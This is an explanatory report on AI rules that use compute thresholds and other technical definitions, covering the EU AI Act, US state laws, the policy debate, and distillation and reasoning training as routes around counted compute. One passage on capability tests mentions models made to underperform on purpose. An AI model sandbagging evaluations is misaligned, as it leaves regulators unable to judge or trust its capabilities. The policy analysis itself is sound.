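# How AI rules based on compute thresholds and other technical definitions are evaded or misapplied

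## AI rules that decide whom they cover by a technical property

Several governments use a technical property to decide which models and companies their artificial intelligence (AI) rules cover. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. California and New York have written a similar test into state law, and the United States uses a performance score to decide which computer chips need an export licence. These are functional definitions, meaning that what they cover depends on a measurable property of a model, a chip or a software licence rather than on a list of names. When the property is the amount of computation used to train a model (its training compute), the cut-off is called a compute threshold.

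Legislators worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and they use the amount of computation as a measurable proxy for that danger. Most of the trouble with functional definitions starts where the proxy doesn't match the danger.

### Why lawmakers use technical tests

A rule meant to prevent harm needs a test that can determine whom it covers before the harm happens. A list of companies would do this, but it would go out of date whenever a new company entered the field. A test based directly on the harm, such as "models capable of catastrophic harm", would leave developers and regulators to argue over whether each model qualifies, possibly until after its release.

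In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) explain why training compute looked like a good solution to this problem. Every model needs it for training. It is a number, so two people with the same records should reach the same answer. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. It is also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms out of the rule's reach. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training at the EU's threshold cost $7–10 million and training at the main American one cost $70–100 million, at prices from around 2024.

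The EU's drafters relied particularly on the timing argument. In Recital 112 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, they wrote that developers plan training runs well ahead and allocate the compute up front. A company can therefore know that it will cross the compute threshold before it does, and the Act requires it to notify the regulator within two weeks of knowing.

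Another recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and the drafters did not claim that compute measures danger.

### Counting operations

Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Training runs are so large that people write the totals as powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Chip controls mostly use a different measure with a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, which stands for the number of operations a chip performs each second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed.

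For a language model, a short formula gives a fair estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model processes in training). The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating from the error how the parameter should change takes about four more operations.

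Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but little more than a third of the 10^26 that American lawmakers have preferred. The formula covers only the main training run, whereas the EU also counts later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of data) and the generation of synthetic training data.

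Training compute tracks capability because of patterns called scaling laws. When developers train a series of increasingly large models on increasing amounts of text, the models' average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly. It roughly follows a power law, with error proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small number. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Developers have kept paying for more compute despite this small reduction because models with lower prediction error also tend to do better at programming, reasoning and recalling facts. According to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

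The curve is limited as a guide for lawmakers because it describes prediction error, and particular abilities can arrive in what Pistillo and colleagues call "occasional surprising leaps". It also assumes that the training method stays the same. A better algorithm or cleaner data achieves the same error with less compute, but the compute threshold in a statute does not change.

### The main instruments

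The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the US federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the estimates that Pistillo and colleagues use, this was roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, so the order targeted models that did not yet exist. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, because these specialised models need far less compute and the government feared their use in making biological weapons.

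The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier, so the European Commission added one in guidelines. A model probably belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft of the guidelines set the figure at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and raising it excluded many smaller models from the presumption. The upper tier covers systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both already on the market.

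The Act also has a functional definition based on licences. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

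| Instrument | Technical test | Legal effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Indicates a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025; the guidelines do not bind courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
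| EU AI Act, Article 53(2) | Free and open-source licence, with parameters public | Lifts documentation duties, except for systemic-risk models | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety duties on developers | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
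| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US chip export controls | A performance score worked out from a chip's specifications | Licence needed to export chips above the cut-off to certain countries | In force since October 2022, with many amendments |

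The European rows are still current after the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, attributes the amendment to implementation problems such as missing technical standards. The Omnibus mostly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. It did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It also kept the timetable for model providers' duties, and the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

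Even lawmakers who favor compute thresholds have rarely relied on compute alone. California's SB 1047 began in February 2024 with only a compute test, and the legislature added a $100 million cost condition before passing it. After the governor vetoed the bill, California passed SB 53 in 2025, which kept the 10^26 threshold but used company size to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

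### Bright lines and open-ended standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A bright-line rule gives a definite answer once the facts are known, while an open-ended standard states a goal and leaves someone to judge each case. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which "Speed Limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. The rule forbids driving at 60 miles an hour even when that is safe, and allows driving at 50 even when that is dangerous. It can still be the better law, because drivers know the limit and the police can enforce it evenly.

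Courts may enforce the wording of a bright-line rule even after the technology has changed. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which charged royalties on devices for making digital copies of music. Congress had digital tape recorders in mind, and its definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The record industry later sued the manufacturer of the Rio, an early MP3 player, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied only from hard drives. The judges accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but ruled that way because the text left them little choice.

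The AI Act combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment. Its 10^25 threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can contest when it notifies the Commission by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider gains nothing by arguing just to delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

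The 10^23 figure is looser still. The European Commission says that a model above it may not be general-purpose and that one below it may be, and it promises to look at each case. It also concedes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Because the figure only guides a case-by-case judgment, developers gain less by gaming it, but those near the line are less sure whether their model counts as general-purpose.

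### Four ways a definition can go wrong

Misclassification, which need not be intentional, occurs when a rule covers a model or company it was not aimed at, or misses one it was. Freshfields gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech. With enough training, it would meet the Commission's 10^23 test because it produces text, although it can do just one job. The Commission excludes such models case by case. Winter and Bullock, again following Schauer, call a rule that covers too much overinclusive and one that covers too little underinclusive. Executive Order 14110 risked being underinclusive because its lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Researchers at Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI trends, pointed out that a model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still fall outside the order if it stayed under 10^26 operations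 and its data was mainly non-biological.

Avoidance means lawfully arranging a model, a product or a company's structure so that the rule does not apply. Harned describes how a company might do this through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The company might train a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell Europeans a student that is nearly as capable but took far less compute to train. Harned doubts this would work, since the Act also lets regulators judge a model by its capabilities. His case is hypothetical, but states have avoided rules with other technical definitions in much the same way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was not "in orbit" under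 the treaty's wording. It took the United States and the Soviet Union until 1979 to agree on a ban that covered the missile, according to Winter and Bullock.

A company evades a rule when it breaches a rule that applies to it through concealment or false reporting. A provider evades the AI Act if it crosses 10^25 FLOP and keeps quiet past the two-week notification deadline, or if it sends the Commission a figure it knows is too low. Providers may also give false answers now that regulators have begun to ask questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests must warn of fines for incorrect or misleading replies.

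Avoidance can be hard to distinguish from evasion, because the difference depends on what the rule covers, which may itself be in dispute. A company that leaves some computation out of its total is evading the threshold if the law counts that computation and avoiding it otherwise.

In inconsistent application, it is the regulator that fails, by treating like cases differently. This can easily happen with training compute because, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Suppose two companies have identical models, each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in that run and another 2 × 10^24 in fine-tuning and synthetic data. If the regulator relied on a published estimate for the first model but asked the second company for a full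 count, it would record 9 × 10^24 for the first and 1.1 × 10^25 for the second. Only the second would exceed the 10^25 threshold, so only that company would have to take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

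## Three views: keep the thresholds, repair them, or replace them

Defenders and critics of compute thresholds agree that training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but they disagree about what legislators should do about it. One group would keep the thresholds and use them only to decide which models to examine more closely. Another would also rewrite the counting rules so that developers cannot gain capability through computation that the law doesn't count. The harshest critics would stop relying on compute, although even they would leave it some role.

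### Keep them as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they start by conceding that compute is related to risk through a series of loose correlations. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Risk, for instance, also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The overall correlation can therefore be much weaker than that of any single step. If, purely for illustration, each step had a correlation of 0.8 and independent noise, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

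Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude metric can justify legal duties that are light and provisional, but that burdensome or permanent duties need a better metric. Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results determine what else it must do. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, can apply from the start, but the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. A developer whose model turns out to be harmless therefore has to do little more than notify the regulator and run the tests.

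Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, although some platforms that large may turn out to be harmless.

Heim and Koessler prefer compute to metrics that follow danger more closely because a filter also has to work early and at low cost. They compare it with tests of what a model can do, and with "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given performance, the effective compute of a model trained with it is twice its raw operation count. The table gives their main judgments.

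| Property | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows risk | Crudely | More closely | As well as the performance score used to calculate it |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No, and researchers disagree about what makes a good test | No, for lack of an agreed method |
| Hard to circumvent | Fairly | No | Depends on the performance score |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No | No |
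| Outsiders can verify it | Yes, with help from cloud companies | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Follows the developer's resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They argue that compute is hard to circumvent. A developer that wants a low score on a capability test can design its model to do badly on that test without making its product worse. But a developer that wants a low operation count has to train less, which produces a weaker model if the architecture and algorithm stay the same. If the weaker model is also less dangerous, it matters little that the rule doesn't cover it.

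This reasoning assumes that the training method stays the same. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms deliver the same capability for less compute, but they regard this as ordinary progress in the field and think regulators should update the threshold in response. They give reasons for both raising and lowering it. A lower threshold would still correspond to the same level of capability, but it would also cover start-ups and universities that can now train such models.

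Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 prompted another defence of compute thresholds. In his veto message, he asked whether lawmakers should judge a system's actual risks instead of the cost and computation that went into it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer in autumn 2024, answers that somebody still has to decide which systems to examine. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. It suggests that a regulator could set the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5, require developers to test every model above it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. The essay argues that this is practical because leading models arrive in waves, and those in each wave have roughly equal capability and use similar compute.

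Without such a filter, the author argues, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Thousands of tests might find a few dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss, but most would be run on models that nobody had reason to fear. A filter based on the number of users would come too late, since nobody can count users before release.

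The essay also calls secret training of a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time) "vanishingly unlikely". Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the author's estimate, and a company that wanted to hide it would have to spend that money and then lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

That argument is plausible for evasion, but it does not apply to avoidance, because a company that lawfully stays under the threshold has nothing to hide. It also depends on training remaining expensive. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost a little under $10 million six years later. Many more organisations could afford it, and each would have less to lose. The argument is strongest for a threshold that rises with the frontier,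 which is the kind the Transformer author has in mind.

### Repair the way the law counts

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept compute as a proxy and look for techniques that make a model more capable without adding much to the compute that the law counts. In the article on the role of compute thresholds that the previous section drew on, Pistillo and colleagues also called for a threshold that works as a filter and comes with a mechanism for updating it. The repair view therefore builds on the first-filter view, and its supporters worry mainly that some capable models will get past the filter.

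One hole in compute thresholds involves fine-tuning. A developer that owns a model just below the threshold and wants a better one could train a new model from scratch, which would cross the threshold, or put a great deal of computation into fine-tuning the model it has. President Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, so fine-tuning might have left the developer outside the order.

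The AI Act does count fine-tuning, but Pistillo and Villalobos find other gaps that affect Europe too. A developer can use an existing model to help train a new one, as in distillation, or enlarge a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. A developer can also get better answers from a model that took less training by using more inference compute, the computation used when a finished model runs.

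Pistillo and Villalobos would add the operations used in fine-tuning to a model's total once they pass a set share of the original training run. An accurate count would be enough for fine-tuning but not for distillation, which is attractive because it takes fewer operations. They recommend that regulators take this saving into account. Suppose a distilled model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a model trained from scratch would have needed three times as much to perform as well. The regulator would treat the distilled model as one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving for each technique, but they warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure it.

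Their advice for the United States no longer applies because the executive order was revoked, but their advice for the EU still does. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators as algorithms improve, so adopting a better test would not always require a new statute.

The repairers and the first-filter camp disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler want regulators to count only pre-training. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, and measuring each version again would burden all of them. But the 1 percent figure is weak support for ignoring later stages of training today, because it predates OpenAI's o1, a late-2024 model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training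 that rewards successful answers.

Their point about burden still matters, and it also applies to distillation. A regulator that adjusts the total for computation saved has to estimate how much would have been used without the technique, rather than just count how much was used. That is close to measuring effective compute, a metric Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using because there is no agreed way to calculate it. The repair would close a gap but give up some of the objectivity that made compute attractive to lawmakers.

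### Replace them

The best-known critique, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models. Cohere based its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. The company has an interest in which models the law covers, but her evidence can be judged separately from that interest.

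Hooker first points out that small models can beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for openly released models, the best daily scores among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and techniques that let a model look things up or reason before it answers. Many of these add little or nothing to training compute. A new architecture could again change the relationship between training compute and performance, as earlier ones did.

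Most of these comparisons are by number of parameters, so they prove less about compute than they seem to. A small model can use a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on enough text. The comparisons also don't rule out the Transformer author's reply that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Both sides can be right if small models keep catching up with the previous year's large models while the newest large models stay ahead. A threshold would then cover new dangers when they first appear but miss them once they spread to smaller models.

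Hooker's objection to the particular numbers is harder to answer. To justify a threshold at 10^25, a legislator would need some reason to expect a dangerous ability to appear around there. Scaling laws are a poor guide, because programming has improved fairly predictably with compute but other skills have improved erratically, and many of the published laws rest on fewer than a hundred models. Hooker found that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. She also observes that a model with safety training can have the same operation count as one without it, though it presents much less risk.

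Hooker does think scale makes some harms worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But these effects appear far below either threshold, so a law aimed at the biggest future models does not address the problems of most models already in use. Heim and Koessler answer that compute should never have been the test for such problems. They would deal with discrimination through rules on how people use AI, and with copyright and privacy through duties on all general-purpose models. They also say Hooker misdescribes the existing laws, which mostly use compute to trigger scrutiny.

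Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. She argues that fixed limits work for blood alcohol and birth weight because those quantities hardly change from year to year. For quantities that do change, governments often use relative measures. The EU, for example, sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income. For AI, regulators could rank models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the risks that concern them most, and audit the top 5 to 10 percent. They could also rank each type of model separately, comparing biology models only with other biology models. The index would still include compute, with better rules for counting it, so Hooker is closer to those who would repair the thresholds than her assessment of the current ones suggests.

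A relative threshold also has drawbacks. A developer planning a training run cannot know whether its model will be in the top tenth, because that depends on what its competitors release. If the index includes capability tests, somebody also has to test the models outside the top tenth to rank them, and the Transformer author warned that this expense would fall on start-ups.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates US banks partly by size. He argues that size can be a workable test because companies generally want to grow. Compute is an expense, so developers would try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

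Ball expects this to undermine thresholds at both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese developers working under US export controls have little compute and must use it efficiently. They adopt new efficiency techniques as researchers publish them, and so reach capabilities that once required a very large training run. Companies such as OpenAI and Google save millions of dollars from small gains in efficiency, and what their employees learn tends to spread. Computation is also getting cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross any fixed threshold.

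He sees two ways for a government to respond. It can keep raising the threshold to match the frontier. The law will then apply only to the largest companies, which in his view already test their models seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below the threshold. Or it can leave the threshold at 10^26 and end up supervising much of the industry.

Later forecasts support his view of how fast a fixed threshold comes to cover more models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10^26. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. A few large companies could account for most of these models, so the forecasts do not establish that the law will reach small firms in similar numbers.

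Ball would drop compute thresholds as triggers for regulating models, although he would allow reporting requirements for training at the frontier. He wants policymakers to adapt existing law to AI, speed up voluntary technical standards and develop good practice for safety testing. These measures would apply regardless of how much compute a model used, but developers could ignore much of the guidance.

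The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2024 that the EU's threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise their models to fall below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous", a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote. Unlike the developers Ball describes, who save compute to save money, these providers would do it to escape the duties. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer that trains less gets a weaker model. Their answer holds only if the developer cannot recover the lost capability in a way that does not count towards the threshold.

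### What has changed since 2024

Hooker restates and widens her case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which the blogger Dubach discussed as a new paper in January 2026. She repeats that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones, and adds that future progress will come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can tailor to their needs, and better ways for people to work with models. Ball's main concession, made by autumn 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, was that the American threshold was a plausible first draft for getting the largest companies to talk to the government. He still rejected thresholds for any rule meant to last or to impose real costs.

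Heim and Koessler acknowledged that their case would weaken if pre-training came to matter less to a model's final capabilities, because compute would then be a worse proxy. They expected any such change to be gradual. Reasoning models have since tested that condition. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warned that a shift of computation from pre-training to running models could have profound effects on governance. He argued that the effects depend on whether companies use the extra inference compute to serve customers or to help train the next model inside the laboratory.

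The evidence so far suggests that training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability but still works. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores across models and found that developers can replace some training compute with inference compute. In one comparison, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of another needed about 14 times as many inference tokens to match its score. The gains from extra inference eventually ran out, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. He was more worried about models that generate training data for their successors, because the cost of producing such data is falling fast and outsiders cannot see whether companies are doing it at scale.

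Ruiloba Portilla did this work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend a far more limited use of compute thresholds, as a filter followed by testing. Mistakes in the filter are tolerable because of that later testing, but a ban on training leaves no model to test.

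California's advisers took a middle position. After his veto, Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. It describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers allow for changes to the metric as well as the number.

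### The factual questions that divide them

The disagreement is partly about what thresholds are for, since a proxy too crude to decide what happens to a model may be good enough to select it for testing. Even people who want thresholds only to select models for testing disagree on four points, and evidence could settle or at least narrow those disagreements.

1. **Can developers get the same capability for less counted compute?** Hooker and Ball think they already do, and that the gap will grow. Heim and Koessler expect slow change that regulators can follow by updating the threshold. The answer depends on how much of a large model's ability a developer can reproduce through distillation, inference compute and similar techniques, and on whether this works for the dangerous abilities as well as for ordinary benchmarks.

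2. **Can regulators fix the count and check it?** Pistillo and Villalobos think that conversion estimates can close the gaps. Heim and Koessler prefer a simple count of pre-training, which cloud companies could help to verify without seeing a developer's secrets. Hooker doubts that the count means much until lawmakers say how to treat systems built from several models. Ball adds that training spread over many data centres could hide its full scale, though he thinks the most extreme version unlikely.

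3. **Do companies change their behaviour because of a threshold?** Wachter's objection requires that they do. Ball's does not, because his developers would economise anyway. If the duties are cheap compared with the value of a better model, companies may simply cross the threshold and comply.

4. **Are the alternatives harder to game?** Heim and Koessler think capability tests are easier to game than compute, since a developer can choose favourable tests or make its model underperform. Hooker would spread the risk over an index of several measures, so that no single one decides the matter. Ball's comparison with banks points towards rules based on the size of the company, which a developer could escape only by staying small or by dividing itself up.

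## How developers can gain capability without using counted training compute

Developers can improve a model in several ways besides a longer pre-training run, and most of these became popular for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest big pre-training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text, though others disputed that. The companies turned to techniques such as teaching models to reason at length.

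The EU set its compute threshold before this change. When it drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to an October 2025 article that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Total training compute was then a fair guide to what a model could do, but it is a worse guide for models that gain much of their ability outside pre-training.

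Pistillo and Villalobos took their estimates of the savings from older experiments done for other purposes. Newer work makes it possible to check some of those estimates.

### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters in the same way as pre-training, but on data chosen for a specific purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems. It usually takes little compute and adds little general ability. It is also very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

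Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a cut-off that would exclude this everyday fine-tuning but include a developer that was in effect retraining its model. They set it at 15 percent of the original training compute. Their reasoning starts from the random variation in a model's prediction error, which is about 1 percent, so that an improvement of 2 percent is unlikely to be chance. They then took a 2022 scaling law in which error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, and calculated how much more compute would cut the error to 98 percent of its former value:

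0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The calculation gives 14.4 percent more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up. But the scaling law describes pre-training, so the calculation assumes that an operation used for fine-tuning improves a model as much as one used for pre-training. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the cut-off would be about 50 percent. They themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute.

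Reasoning training is a stronger reason to doubt that all operations are equal. The developer gives the model problems in mathematics or programming, lets it write out its attempts, and rewards those that reach the right answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to work through problems in steps and write more before answering. When answers can't be checked simply, the developer may train a separate "reward model" to score the attempts. Epoch AI says current rules overlook the extra compute this takes.

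The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the company's early reasoning model on its high setting. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The article estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

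The article acknowledges that these figures are partly guesswork. It is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the company has not published how much compute o1 needed. Part of the improvement also came from using more inference compute to let o1 reason for longer when it answered the questions. The article's other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

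If the estimate for o1 is right, its reasoning training falls below the 15 percent cut-off, so a regulator using that cut-off would ignore the stage that produced the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain". Using the usual relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark scores, it estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on each of three science and mathematics benchmarks. On such tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25. All three benchmarks have definite right answers, so the gain could be quite different for other abilities.

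Lowering the threshold can compensate for a better algorithm that everyone uses, because every model then gets more from each operation. It would not solve the problem of reasoning training, because two models can have the same total training compute and very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between reasoning training and other training. A regulator that lowered the threshold tenfold to cover the stronger model would also cover many weak models that had no reasoning training.

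The gap may shrink as developers use more compute at this stage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training can't stay a small share of total compute for long, and the EU counts it. Large amounts of this training may also bring smaller gains. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, with little apparent improvement, although he calls this evidence inconclusive.

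OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to the company's focus on post-training a smaller model. Epoch's researchers expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from one correct answer at a time. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the training program penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to "Paris". In distillation, the teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of them. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by researchers at Apple, use a penalty that can be written in simplified form as:

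penalty = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. A common explanation for why this works is that the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong tokens are nearly right. A developer that can see only the teacher's written answers can still train a student on that text.

Three computations contribute to the student's abilities: training the teacher, running it to produce the training material, and training the student. If only the last is counted, the total can be very small. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

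Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques, in which a trained agent helps to train another through reinforcement learning, can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times. The evidence is mixed. Some of the studies they cite report that the student has fewer parameters than the teacher, which is not the same as using less compute. Others compare the student's compute with the teacher's, although the student may be weaker. The relevant comparison is with a model trained from scratch to the same performance. In the one such comparison they give for distilled language models, the best distilled model needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The reinforcement-learning studies found savings closer to tenfold.

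Busbridge and colleagues tested when distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training, varying the size and training of both students and teachers. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training stayed below a limit, which rose with the student's size, and the teacher either already existed or had another use. A developer that needed just one student and had no teacher did better to train the student directly. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation. A better teacher could produce a worse student if the student lacked the capacity to imitate it.

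Building a large teacher only to get one small model under a threshold would therefore waste compute, although a company might do it anyway to avoid the duties. A company that already has a suitable teacher gets the saving without the extra compute. However, these experiments were small, and even a model with the largest size and the most data in the study would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The experiments also covered distillation as a replacement for pre-training, whereas many developers now use a teacher's answers in post-training.

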